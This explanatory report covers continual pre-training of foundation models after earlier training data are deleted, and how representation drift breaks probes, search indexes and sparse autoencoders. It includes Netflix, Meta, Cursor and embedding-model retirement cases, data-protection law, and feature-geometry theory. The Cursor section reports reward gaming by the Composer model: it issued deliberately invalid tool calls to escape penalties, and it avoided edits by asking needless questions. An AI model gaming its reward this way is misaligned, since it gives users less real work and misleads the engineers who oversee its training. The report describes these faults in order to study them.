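# Continually trained foundation models whose training data are gone, and the tools built on their representations

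## What these models are and what depends on them

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, usually unlabeled text or images, that many people then adapt to their own tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term, using as examples the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. When such a model goes out of date, its developer can train a new one from scratch on a larger corpus or train the existing one further in successive stages, each on new data. The second approach is called continual training.

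Sometimes the data from earlier stages of training no longer exist, or the people studying the model cannot access them. This matters more when other programs depend on the model. Search engines, content filters and research instruments often take as input the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer. These programs are called downstream tools, and engineers fit each one to a particular version of the model. When the version changes, the tool may fail, and the data that would help explain the change may be gone.

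### A running example

In this invented example, a company runs a messaging service for small businesses and maintains its own language model. It trained the first version, checkpoint 0, on a large web crawl and the first 30 days of user records (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights). Every month it trains the model further on the latest 30 days of records and releases the result as checkpoint 1, checkpoint 2 and so on. It deletes the text of each record after 30 days.

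In the first month its engineers built three tools on checkpoint 0, and they have not rebuilt them since:

- A search index holds one vector for each support case, so that staff can find earlier cases that resemble a new one. The deletion rule covers the text of the cases. The vectors stay, each with a short note on how the case ended.
- A harmful-content probe flags threats and fraud. Staff labelled several thousand messages by hand to train it. The company still has the labels, which are useless without the messages.
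- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the model's internal vectors into features that a person can name. The engineers chose the names by reading the messages that activated each feature most strongly. They kept the names.

When the company releases checkpoint 12, it has the records for only one of the thirteen batches of training, and a month later it has none.

### One stage of continual training

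Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, start each stage of training from a checkpoint. They discard the optimizer state from earlier training, a set of running averages that govern how far each weight moves next, because openly published models may come without one. Rodas, Montesino and colleagues (2025) write more broadly in *DIET-CP* that developers usually release only the weights, without information that others would need to continue the training.

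Next the developer chooses the data. The training objective, as in the original run, is to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, so the new text needs no labels. If older text is still available, the developer can mix some in, which is called replay.

The developer then sets the learning rate, a number that scales every change to the weights. A common schedule raises it quickly to a maximum η_max and lets it fall along a cosine curve:

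η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

Here p runs from 0 to 1 as the learning rate falls. In the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, the learning rate in the original training peaked at 3×10⁻⁴ and ended at 3×10⁻⁵. Continuing at that final rate caused the least forgetting. Raising the rate again and letting it fall a second time made the model learn the new data markedly better, but it also forgot more. Each stage of training therefore requires choosing how much forgetting to accept in order to learn the new data better.

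Finally, the developer runs the training, tests the result and releases it. In the simplest case the architecture stays the same, so the new checkpoint's internal vectors are the same length as the old one's. Tools built for the old checkpoint will then run on the new vectors without an error message, whether or not their output still makes sense.

Training afresh, by contrast, starts from random weights and uses all the old and new data together. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues on an October 2025 seminar of 23 researchers, describes this as the prevailing practice and as unsustainable. Ibrahim and colleagues compared continually trained models with models trained afresh. The continually trained models performed about as well on average, with much less computation, when they used 5% replay for a shift between two English corpora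 and 25% for a shift from English to German. Both shifts were tested at 405 million parameters, and the English one also at 10 billion. The result is less encouraging for the invented company, because both training afresh and replay need the old data.

Continual pre-training differs from fine-tuning in purpose, data and scale. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues distinguish continual pre-training, which updates a model's general representations on broad, often unlabelled data, from continual fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks with labelled or structured examples. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, likewise defines continual pre-training by its new unlabelled text and by the attempt to preserve broad competence. *TFGN* (2026), which proposes a method for continual pre-training, uses a billion unlabelled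 tokens per stage and gives 1,000 to 25,000 instruction examples per task as typical of continual fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy for one task can be kept alongside the unchanged original, whereas the company's monthly update replaces the model that everything else depends on.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights. Each training step adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the current batch, and the ordinary training objective does not protect what the network learned from earlier batches. Performance on old material can therefore collapse while performance on new material improves, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

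Researchers disagree about how severe forgetting is in large language models. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models on 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, one month at a time. This is the closest published parallel to the invented company, except that the researchers kept all the data and could measure what the models forgot. Models trained on only the newest month at each step forgot the older months significantly. By contrast, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, further trained six published models on web pages gathered after each model's knowledge cutoff, and five of the six improved even on questions about news from before the cutoff. They attribute this mainly to repetition, because only 30–40% of the addresses in the new snapshots had never appeared in an earlier crawl.

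Repetition can hardly be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each month, so their snapshots should repeat one another too. But they ran 113 successive updates and measured how well the model still predicted old pages, whereas Öncel and colleagues ran a single round of further training on models that had already seen trillions of tokens, then tested them with quiz questions. The company has more reason to worry than the newer averages suggest, because its number of training stages is closer to that of the longer experiment and its users' messages are less likely to recur than web pages.

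Individual answers also changed more than those averages show. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models, lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, but 8.5% of its answers went from right to wrong and 8.2% went from wrong to right.

The classical way to measure forgetting is to repeat old tests. For foundation models, Kanan and colleagues note, comprehensive benchmarks are very expensive and still cover the model's abilities only sparsely. The company cannot repeat its old tests, because any test messages it set aside in March are gone along with the rest. In a talk at the same seminar, Gido van de Ven presented evidence that forgetting in a network's representations can seem small in absolute terms, but tends to be as severe as forgetting in its outputs when measured relative to how much the network had learned from the task. If that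 holds for large language models, a model whose answers look stable may still have changed in the representations that downstream tools read.

### How training data go missing

Lost data are training data that an analyst cannot consult. The cause of the loss determines who lacks access and whether anyone could restore it.

| Form of loss | What happened | Who lacks access |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | The system trained on a stream as it arrived and kept no copy | Everyone, once the stream has passed |
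| Deleted | The holder erased its copy, under a retention rule or on request | Everyone, if no other copy exists |
| Withdrawn | A publisher stopped distributing a dataset | Newcomers; earlier downloaders may still have it |
| Expired | A time-limited licence ran out | The developer, who has lost the right to use the data; the licensor still has them |
| Held elsewhere | The data stayed with a hospital, a customer or a user's device | The developer and outside auditors; the data's holder has them |
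| Secret | The developer keeps the data and does not publish them | Outsiders only |

Training data can therefore be lost to one person but not to another. A developer may hold a corpus that an outside auditor will never see, and a hospital may hold records that the developer never saw in readable form. The company's records go through two of these forms of loss, since they are secret for 30 days and after that nobody has them.

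Secrecy is the best documented of the six. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 language-model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. None met the criterion for giving outsiders access to the data. Of the 27 releases that offered downloadable weights but little of the development material, one met the criterion for disclosing its public datasets. Failing a criterion means only that the documents fell short of a fairly strict requirement, and several developers described their data in part. An analyst also cannot assume that an earlier report still describes a later model. Between adjacent releases in the same family, disclosure scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. A published dataset can also be a fraction of the real one. *Dated Data* (2024), a study of knowledge cutoffs, notes that the public version of RefinedWeb,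 a web corpus, is a sample of 600 billion of its 5 trillion tokens.

Research mostly treats the other forms of loss as practical constraints. Li and colleagues mention that old data may expire and need removal, which would raise the cost of replay, but they leave that cost out of their study. Bell and colleagues describe organisations that keep proprietary data on their own premises and privacy rules that forbid sharing raw user data. As a partial substitute in such cases, they suggest that the developer store compact internal vectors of past examples instead of the examples themselves. However, those vectors come from one checkpoint, and the next may encode the same examples differently.

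Even a complete list of the documents in a corpus does not show the order in which a model trained on them, and that order affects the result. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted along a fixed path. When they reversed the path, the pattern of what the first network retained also reversed, and when they shuffled the path, the pattern disappeared. This was a toy network, but Ibrahim and colleagues saw a related effect in language models, where the training recipe that worked on a mixed corpus gave poor results when they fed in the same corpus one domain at a time. Korte and colleagues observe that developers usually do not publish a foundation model's pretraining corpus, and that where they have released both the corpus and its order, the order is a random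 shuffle. The company's release dates fix the order of the months, but the order within each month survives only if someone kept the training logs.

### Representations and the tools that read them

When a language model processes a message, each layer of the network turns the previous layer's output into a new vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long. An engineer picks a layer, perhaps averages over the tokens, and obtains one vector for the whole message, called its representation. Training determines the numbers in this vector, without anyone assigning a meaning to each one, and further training can change them. If h₀(x) is the representation of message x at checkpoint 0 and h₆(x) is its representation at checkpoint 6, the difference h₆(x) − h₀(x) is called representation drift.

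A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads one property from the representation. It computes a score s = w·h + b, where the weights w and the offset b are learned from labelled examples, and it flags the message if s is above zero. Suppose that representations have two numbers, w = (1, 0) and b = −1. If a threatening message has the representation (2, 0) under checkpoint 0, its score is 1 and the probe flags it. If the same message has the representation (0.5, 2) under checkpoint 6, its score is −0.5 and the probe does not flag it. The model may still separate threats from ordinary messages just as well, but along a direction that the probe does not measure. The probe is then a stale tool, meaning that it fits an earlier checkpoint and performs worse on the current one.

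For every old case xᵢ, the company's search index stores a vector vᵢ = h₀(xᵢ). When a new message q arrives, the index ranks the cases by the cosine of the angle between vectors, h(q)·vᵢ / (‖h(q)‖ ‖vᵢ‖), and returns the closest. If checkpoint 6 computes the query vector, the index compares h₆(q) with h₀(xᵢ). These vectors belong to different coordinate systems, so the angle between them may not mean anything. The usual fix is to run every old case through the new checkpoint, but the company can't do that because it has deleted the text.

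An SAE reads the whole vector. It computes a long list of activations, z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the vector as ĥ = W_d z + b_d. In the standard form, its training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most activations at zero, so that a handful of entries from a dictionary of many thousands accounts for each message. Each column of W_d is a direction in representation space, which engineers hope corresponds to a feature such as "mentions a refund". After an update, the reconstruction may get worse, which is easy to measure. A column may also keep responding, but to something else. To check for this, engineers must read new messages that activate it, because they no longer have the ones used to name the feature.

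The company could keep checkpoint 0 running just to serve the index and the probe, but it would then be paying for a second model that wasn't trained on data from later months. Keeping checkpoint 0 also wouldn't help with the SAE if the SAE is meant to show what the current model is doing.

### Three separate questions

The model may have learned a customer's address, a regional dialect or a prejudice from the lost May records. If the records still existed, an investigator could search them for the address and then test whether the model reproduces it. Without them, the investigator has to guess what to look for, and anything found by chance in the model's output could have come from any of the thirteen batches or from the original web crawl.

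The company can partly check whether the old tools still work by labelling a few hundred of this month's messages and counting the probe's errors. If the probe's accuracy has dropped since January, the model may have drifted, or users may have started writing different messages. Running the original test messages through the new checkpoint would distinguish between these explanations, but the company has deleted those messages.

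Bommasani and colleagues warned that a foundation model's defects pass to all the models adapted from it. Their warning was about adapted models. Probes and indexes may inherit defects too, but experiments would need to confirm this. Suppose that one month's records included many fraudulent messages written to look like routine invoices, and that training on them moved the representations of fraud and invoices closer together. A new probe fitted to that checkpoint could miss such fraud and still score well on the messages staff happened to label. Refitting the probe to each new checkpoint would keep it up to date but would not correct this fault.

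## What is known about deployed systems and vanished data

Each real deployment described here differs from the invented company in some respect. At Netflix, many tools use vectors from one model that the company keeps updating. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model from users' behaviour several times a day. OpenAI and Google have retired embedding models that their customers had used to build search indexes. Engineers have described in some detail how these systems change, but they have written much less about how long anyone keeps the data.

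### Recommendation models at Netflix and Meta

A recommendation model predicts what a person will watch, buy or click next from a record of what they did before. Netflix trains a large one on its members' viewing histories. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a third-party collection of case studies, summarises Netflix's account of the model. The model computes vectors for members, videos, games and genres, and batch jobs store them. Other teams then use the stored vectors as inputs to their own models, or to shortlist titles a member might like.

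Netflix adds titles all the time, so it has to keep updating its model. According to ZenML, retraining on every member's full history is too large a job to do often, so the company needs to train the model incrementally. Each new title also needs a new vector, a complication language models mostly avoid because their vocabulary of tokens stays the same.

Each new version of a model can disrupt the tools that use the old one. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) describe the vectors from different training runs at Netflix as completely incompatible. They give the hypothetical example of an application that samples 10 million users a day and learns from the past three months of their vectors, about 900 million in all. If Netflix retrained the base model from scratch every day, the application's owners would have to recompute all 900 million vectors daily.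 Retraining once a month would reduce the work, but the vectors would fall behind what people were watching.

Their remedy is a linear transformation that maps each new version's vectors into the space of an earlier one. In their test, it raised the average cosine similarity between the same user's vectors two weeks apart from 0.013 to 0.82. The lower figure probably overstates the problem for a continually trained model. Nothing makes the coordinates match between two runs that start from different random weights, but a model that continues from its last checkpoint starts with the old coordinates.

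To fit the transformation, Netflix needs the title vectors from the previous version but no viewing records. An operator that had deleted its logs could therefore still use this method if it had stored those vectors. Recomputing the old user vectors requires each user's history. Zielnicki and Hsiao treat recomputation as slow and costly, but it would be impossible if the histories had expired. They do not state how long Netflix keeps its logs, so this is a documented case of a changing model putting tools at risk, but not of lost data.

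ZenML also describes a more ordinary delay at Netflix, between when a batch job computes a vector and when another model uses it. A member's stored vector may not reflect what they watched this morning, even if the model has not changed. Anyone who sees a recommendation tool getting worse would have to rule out this delay before blaming a model update.

Meta transfers knowledge in a similar way from its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, GEM, to downstream models throughout its advertising system. It calls GEM the largest foundation model for recommendation in the industry (Meta, 2025). Knowledge transfer often means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Unlike the invented company's probe, a model trained this way would keep working when GEM changed, because what it learned is stored in its own weights. For the same reason, it could keep a fault after engineers had corrected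 GEM. Meta's account concerns performance gains, so whether this has happened is unknown.

### A coding model that changes every few hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates Composer, the model that writes and edits code for its users. Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current checkpoint. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests to catch serious regressions, and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good.

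Cursor's cycle takes about five hours at its fastest, according to Jackson and colleagues. At that pace Cursor would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year, compared with the invented company's twelve. The real number is probably lower, since not every cycle will be that fast.

Jackson and colleagues also want each batch of data to come from the checkpoint they are training. Older interactions would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. An interaction therefore loses much of its training value within hours, which removes one of the usual reasons for keeping it, though Cursor may have others. Jackson and colleagues give no retention period and mention no tool that reads Composer's internal vectors. Their account shows how fast a deployed model can change, which matters to anyone planning to build such a tool.

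Cursor's engineers report two faults that Composer learned from this training, and both affect what an investigator would need to have kept. Composer often issues tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. The engineers at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

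A perfect copy of the data used in training would have contained no broken calls. The explanation was in the examples the engineers had filtered out and the rule they used to filter them.

The other fault was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They needed only a running record of how often Composer edited code to spot the problem, not old data, and they needed the reward function to explain it. An operator that must delete its users' text could still keep the record and the reward function, since neither has to contain anyone's messages.

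### Retired embedding models

An embedding model takes a text or an image and returns only a vector. Customers of OpenAI and Google send documents to such a model over the internet, store the vectors it returns, and later compare new queries with them. Only the provider has the model, so when the provider shuts it down, customers can no longer compute query vectors that are comparable with the stored ones.

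In 2023, OpenAI made the largest such change recorded here. It announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that customers had until 4 January 2024 to move from 16 older embedding models to a newer one, text-embedding-ada-002. The newer model already accounted for 99.9% of embedding use, so few requests were affected. OpenAI offered to pay for embedding customers' content again, but this could not help a customer who had kept the vectors and thrown away the documents.

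According to Google's developer guide, *Embeddings*, the vector spaces of gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible, so customers who upgrade must embed all their existing data again. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so a customer who changed the model for queries but not for documents would get bad rankings and no error message.

Complete shutdowns are easier to notice. A user of the forum software Discourse reported in *Discourse Gemini's embedding-001 Call error* that a feature had stopped working that day because Google's service could no longer find the model embedding-001. Developers got similar errors early in 2026, and a reply in *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026) confirmed that Google had deprecated both models and recommended gemini-embedding-001 instead.

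Customers do not always know when a model will be retired. In *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a customer had received an email asking for an upgrade by the end of October 2025, but found no retirement date on the Google Cloud page and read January 2026 in a Google blog post. Part of the confusion comes from Google offering the same model through two services. AI Tools History Archive's *Google text-embedding-004* records a shutdown on 14 January 2026 in the Gemini API, while Google Cloud gave a retirement date of 1 April 2027 for a model of that name.

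A provider can also set a discontinuation date for a model that had none. In the forum thread *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, the user geco1235 asked whether newer Google models preserve the old vector space. The user was told that customers must embed their entire text database again, and that the model in question had no discontinuation date. Google Cloud has since set one, also 1 April 2027.

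In April 2026 OpenAI mistakenly told customers that it would retire the widely used model text-embedding-3-small, and then corrected itself, as the thread *Deprecation notice* records. Before the correction, one developer in the thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* asked OpenAI to publish the weights, because switching models would mean embedding the entire history again. Another described the model as part of their company's product flows. Publishing the weights would help even customers who had lost their original documents, because they could run the old model on new queries indefinitely and never need to embed the old documents again.

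In November 2026, OpenAI's list of coming retirements included no embedding models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Six months is plenty of time for a customer who still has the documents to embed them again, but the notice would not help the invented company, which no longer has them.

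These cases are a better guide to the work involved than to the size of the drift. The invented company's monthly update changes an existing model, so the vectors should move less than they do when a customer switches to a different model.

### Withdrawn datasets and passing streams

LAION-5B was a public list of more than five billion links to images, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 its publisher, the German non-profit LAION, took it offline after researchers at Stanford University found that it contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

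Someone who studies those early image models today can therefore consult most of the list, but not the part that caused the withdrawal. The cleaned version can answer general questions about the models' training data, but it can't be used to find out how the removed images affected the models, and the law rightly prevents most people from trying. The list also never contained the images themselves, so some entries stop working when a website closes or changes a picture.

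Books3 was a dataset containing the text of nearly 200,000 books. Meta used it to train its first LLaMA language model, among others. The dataset's host removed it in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish group that represents rights holders. The loss is limited because the books are still in libraries and shops, and an analyst can test a model on a passage from a novel without the file that the developer used. The exact file matters for narrower questions, such as whether a scanning error in one copy turned up in the model's output.

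With both datasets, the original developers are often better placed than their critics, provided they kept their copies and have the right to use them.

A large physics simulation can produce more output than a laboratory can store, so researchers sometimes train a network while the simulation runs and discard each batch after use, without saving it to disk. This resembles the invented company's deletion rule, except that the company cannot regenerate its customer data from last May. Researchers who keep the code, settings and random seeds can rerun the simulation and get the same data or something statistically very close to them.

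### Deletion and the law

European data protection law gives companies reasons to delete personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars them from keeping such data longer than its purpose requires and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. The United Kingdom has its own version of these rules.

Regulators and litigants have also forced companies to destroy copies of data, and sometimes the models built with them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2025 Anthropic agreed, in a settlement with book authors, to destroy files it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement did not require it to destroy any model, so any model trained on the files may stay in use after they are gone.

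The Information Commission's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, reported in October 2026 on its supervision of ten developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All ten have made or committed to changes, including clearer public information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically hard to comply with the law, and has raised this with the government.

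Some of the difficulty arises even when the developer still has the data. According to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the ICO found that many developers do not understand well enough whether their training sets contain personal data, and that they struggle to answer requests from individuals whose data they cannot easily find in a large corpus. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) gives an example of the vague notices that the ICO criticised, a statement that training data "may incidentally include personal data". A developer that has deleted such a corpus can no longer check it to write a more specific notice.

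Deleting the text may also leave personal data behind. TLT explains that, in the ICO's view, embeddings that result from training on personal data can still be personal data. If that reasoning extends to stored vectors, the invented company's search index may fall under the same rule that required the company to delete the messages.

Whether the model itself contains personal data depends on the case. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, a developer must consider whether someone could use the model to single out one person, link several records to the same person, or extract the data. These tests are sensible, but without its records the invented company could run them only for a customer who provides her own details.

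The same customer might then ask the company to remove her data from the weights. TLT notes that the ICO is monitoring machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain items. Most unlearning methods take those items as input, so erasing the text to comply with her first request may make the second harder to carry out.

### What a training-data summary can answer

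Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template calls for the names of large public datasets, descriptions of other sources such as licensed and user data, and a list of the web domains that supplied the most text.

Suppose the invented company publishes such a summary, and it includes the line "customer support messages, May, English and Spanish". A customer wants to know if the model learned from her complaint of 12 May. The company would write the same summary whether the May data contained her complaint or a different English message of the same length in its place. She therefore can't get her answer from the summary, even if it is entirely true.

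A list of domains narrows the search, but it also can't confirm whether a particular article was in the training data. A developer may have crawled a newspaper's website and skipped one article, or collected the article and later discarded it as a duplicate. Conversely, the model may have learned the article from a copy on another site even though the newspaper isn't on the list. Small sites may not be listed, since the template asks for roughly the largest tenth of the domains.

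A summary of the training data can sometimes show that a document was not used. For example, if the company truthfully reports that it used no customer messages, then it did not use any particular customer message. The reader has to trust the company's report, because developers rarely give outsiders access to the data, as Islam and Zaman found. To answer yes or no for a single document, the company would need a record of each document, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file), made before it deleted the text.

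### How often tools fail

Nobody can estimate a failure rate from these cases. Netflix engineers had a solution to present, so they wrote about vectors that stopped matching. Google's and OpenAI's retirements are public because the companies had to warn outside customers, which a company that breaks its own internal index doesn't have to do. People also post on forums when a tool returns an error, but they may never complain if it returns worse results without one.

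The weaknesses the ICO found among ten developers may likewise be more or less common in the rest of the industry. The ICO chose its original eleven partly because it thought them likely to be breaking the rules, and also for their UK market share and use of higher-risk datasets. It paused its work with the eleventh, X.AI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system.

OpenAI's 99.9% figure is one of the few with a denominator, but it measures the share of traffic that had already moved to the newer model. It doesn't show how many customers had old indexes, or how many of them no longer had the documents to rebuild those indexes. To calculate a failure rate, someone would have to list every tool that read a model's representations before an update and test each one afterwards, including those nobody had complained about.

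## Theory of how an update affects a tool that stays fixed

Even without a failure rate, some geometry can explain how an update breaks a tool and when refitting would repair it. Most of this theory rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model builds a representation by adding up vectors, one for each feature present in the input. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use it to describe catastrophic forgetting. They write a representation as

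h(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + f₃(x)φ₃ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in message x, and the feature vector φᵢ is the direction and length the model uses to encode that feature. If a message contains a threat and a refund request, both at strength 1, its representation is the sum of those two feature vectors.

A reader is a vector r that recovers one feature by a dot product, so that r·h(x) ≈ fᵢ(x). The invented company's harmful-content probe is a reader with an offset added. The model's later layers also contain readers, in effect, and training adjusts those readers along with the features, but the company's probe stays fixed.

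### Rotation and scaling

Masip and colleagues break every change to a feature vector into a rotation, which changes its direction, and a scaling, which changes its length. Suppose each representation has two numbers, and the feature vectors are (1, 0) for threats and (0, 1) for refund requests. A tool that reads threats with r = (1, 0) gets 1 from a threat and 0 from a refund request.

An update then rotates both feature vectors by 30°, to (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). The fixed reader now returns 0.87 times the strength of the threat minus 0.5 times the strength of the refund request. A message with both at full strength scores 0.37, down from 1. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. The update destroys no information, and a refitted reader, (0.87, 0.5), again returns exactly 1 for the threat and 0 for the refund request.

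The same rotation would disrupt the company's search index. Suppose the index holds one old case at 0° and another at 25°, and a customer sends a message identical to the first. The new checkpoint places the message at 30°, so the index ranks the second case, which is 5° away, above the exact match.

Halving the length of every vector leaves the index's rankings unchanged, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but it can change the probe's decisions. In the earlier probe example, where the offset is −1, a threat's vector shrinks from (2, 0) to (1, 0) and its score drops from 1 to 0, which is too low to flag.

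An update can degrade a fixed tool without changing the model's outputs. If one layer's output rotates and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the two changes cancel. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. In these networks, many settings of the weights compute the same function with different hidden representations. In a simulation that moved the weights at random among those settings, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon performed much worse, although the network's outputs stayed the same.

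### Allocated capacity

Feature vectors can also move relative to one another, and then a common rotation no longer describes the change. To measure how separate a feature is from the rest, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, interpret capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the model gives to a feature, and they prove that the capacities in a layer add up to no more than its number of dimensions. Rotating or scaling all the vectors together leaves every capacity unchanged, so capacity can't reveal the misalignment in the 30° example.

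If the threat feature is at (1, 0), as it was originally, and an update moves the refund feature to (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is 0.8 and the threat feature's capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.64), or 0.61. A reader pointing along the threat vector now returns the threat feature's strength plus 0.8 times the refund feature's strength. If the two strengths are independent and have equal variance, the threat feature accounts for 61% of the variance in that reading. Scherlis and colleagues show that capacity has this meaning in general, as the squared correlation between a feature and a reading taken along its own vector.

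When features overlap, scaling one feature's vector also redistributes capacity between them. Halving the length of the threat vector lowers its capacity from 0.61 to 0.28 and raises the refund feature's to 0.86. Masip and colleagues call this loss of length "fading." A feature can therefore lose capacity when an overlapping feature's vector gets longer, even if its own vector doesn't change.

A perfect linear readout requires a feature's reader to be perpendicular to the other features' vectors, but those vectors need not be perpendicular to one another (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*). In the example, the reader (1, −4/3) gives exactly 1 for the threat vector (1, 0) and 0.8 − (4/3 × 0.6) = 0 for the refund vector, although the two vectors are not perpendicular. This contradicts Masip and colleagues, who claim that a perfect linear readout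 is possible only when a feature's vector is perpendicular to all the others, and that later layers cannot recover lost capacity.

The exact reader is longer, which makes it more sensitive to noise. Suppose each number in the representation contains independent noise, meaning variation that the listed features don't account for. The noise in a reading grows in proportion to the reader's length, and (1, −4/3) has length 5/3, so it amplifies noise 1.67 times. Garg and colleagues prove a related result, without noise, that if all feature vectors and readers have length at most 1, nearly exact reading forces the feature vectors to be nearly perpendicular. The claim by Masip and colleagues is therefore nearly right for short readers, though they don't state that restriction.

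Capacity can also stay the same when a feature becomes harder to read. Suppose the threat vector fades to (0.5, 0) while the refund vector stays at (0, 1). The threat feature's capacity is still 1, but an exact reader must now be (2, 0), which doubles the noise. Measured by noise, the faded feature is harder to read than the overlapping one with a capacity of 0.61. Scherlis and colleagues define an alternative capacity that first stretches the space until the feature vectors spread evenly in all directions. Both overlapping features score 1 on it because a linear reader can separate them perfectly, but it doesn't account for noise either.

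With more features than dimensions, exact reading can fail even without noise. If we add a third feature at (0, 1) to the overlapping pair, a threat reader would have to be perpendicular to both (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and only the zero vector is. Real models face this problem because a representation has thousands of dimensions and, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out, there are many more concepts than that.

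Approximate reading still works if few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, about k² log m dimensions are enough to read any of m features linearly when at most k are active, and that nearly that many are necessary. A nonlinear method needs only about k log(m/k), also in the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, finds that for a given set of active features, about k log m dimensions are enough for linear reading with high probability. A linear probe could therefore work on almost every message but fail on one with a certain combination of features. An update that rearranges the feature vectors would change which combinations cause failures, so the company's probe could keep its average accuracy while missing different threats.

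### Which updates move a feature

Masip and colleagues analyse a small model that they call the feature-reader model. It takes the feature strengths as given, encodes them with feature vectors that training can move freely, and predicts a label ŷ = w·h(x) with a reader w. After learning task A, it trains on task B by gradient descent to reduce the squared error between ŷ and the correct label y. On average, one step changes feature i's vector by

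Δφᵢ = −η(Σⱼ γⱼKᵢⱼ − βᵢ)w

Here η is the learning rate, γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the new reader responds to feature j, Kᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ over the new data, and βᵢ is the average of yfᵢ. (Masip and colleagues write Σᵢⱼ for Kᵢⱼ.) Since ŷ = Σⱼ γⱼfⱼ, the expression in brackets equals the average of (ŷ − y)fᵢ, the prediction error weighted by the strength of feature i.

A feature therefore moves only if it appears in the new data and the model makes systematic errors when it does. It moves along w, the direction of the new task's reader. Suppose the threat vector is (1, 0), w is (0.6, 0.8), η is 0.1, and the weighted error is −0.5, meaning the model predicts too low when threats appear. The vector then moves by 0.05w to (1.03, 0.04), which makes it 3% longer and turns it about 2° towards w.

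A training step changes a fixed tool's reading of feature i by r·Δφᵢ, where r is the tool's reader. This change is proportional to r·w, where w is the new task's reader, so it is zero if r and w are perpendicular. But training also moves w along a weighted sum of the active features' vectors, so w may not stay perpendicular to r, and later steps may then change the reading.

In the best case, the two tasks use entirely separate features. A feature with strength 0 throughout the new data has a weighted error of 0 and does not move. However, many training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step and, in this model, makes unused features fade. Other features can also turn towards the unused one, which lowers its capacity and adds interference to the tool's reading whenever a message contains both.

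Masip and colleagues identify the worst case as two tasks that share features but use them in conflicting ways. For example, the phrase "final notice" might mostly precede threats in the company's January messages, but appear in a retailer's cheerful sale reminders in May. A new reader that responds to the features in these messages would make large errors, and each training step would push all the features active at the time, including some unrelated to the conflict. They also single out shared features that are uninformative about the new task, because training on that task does not encourage the model to keep them separate.

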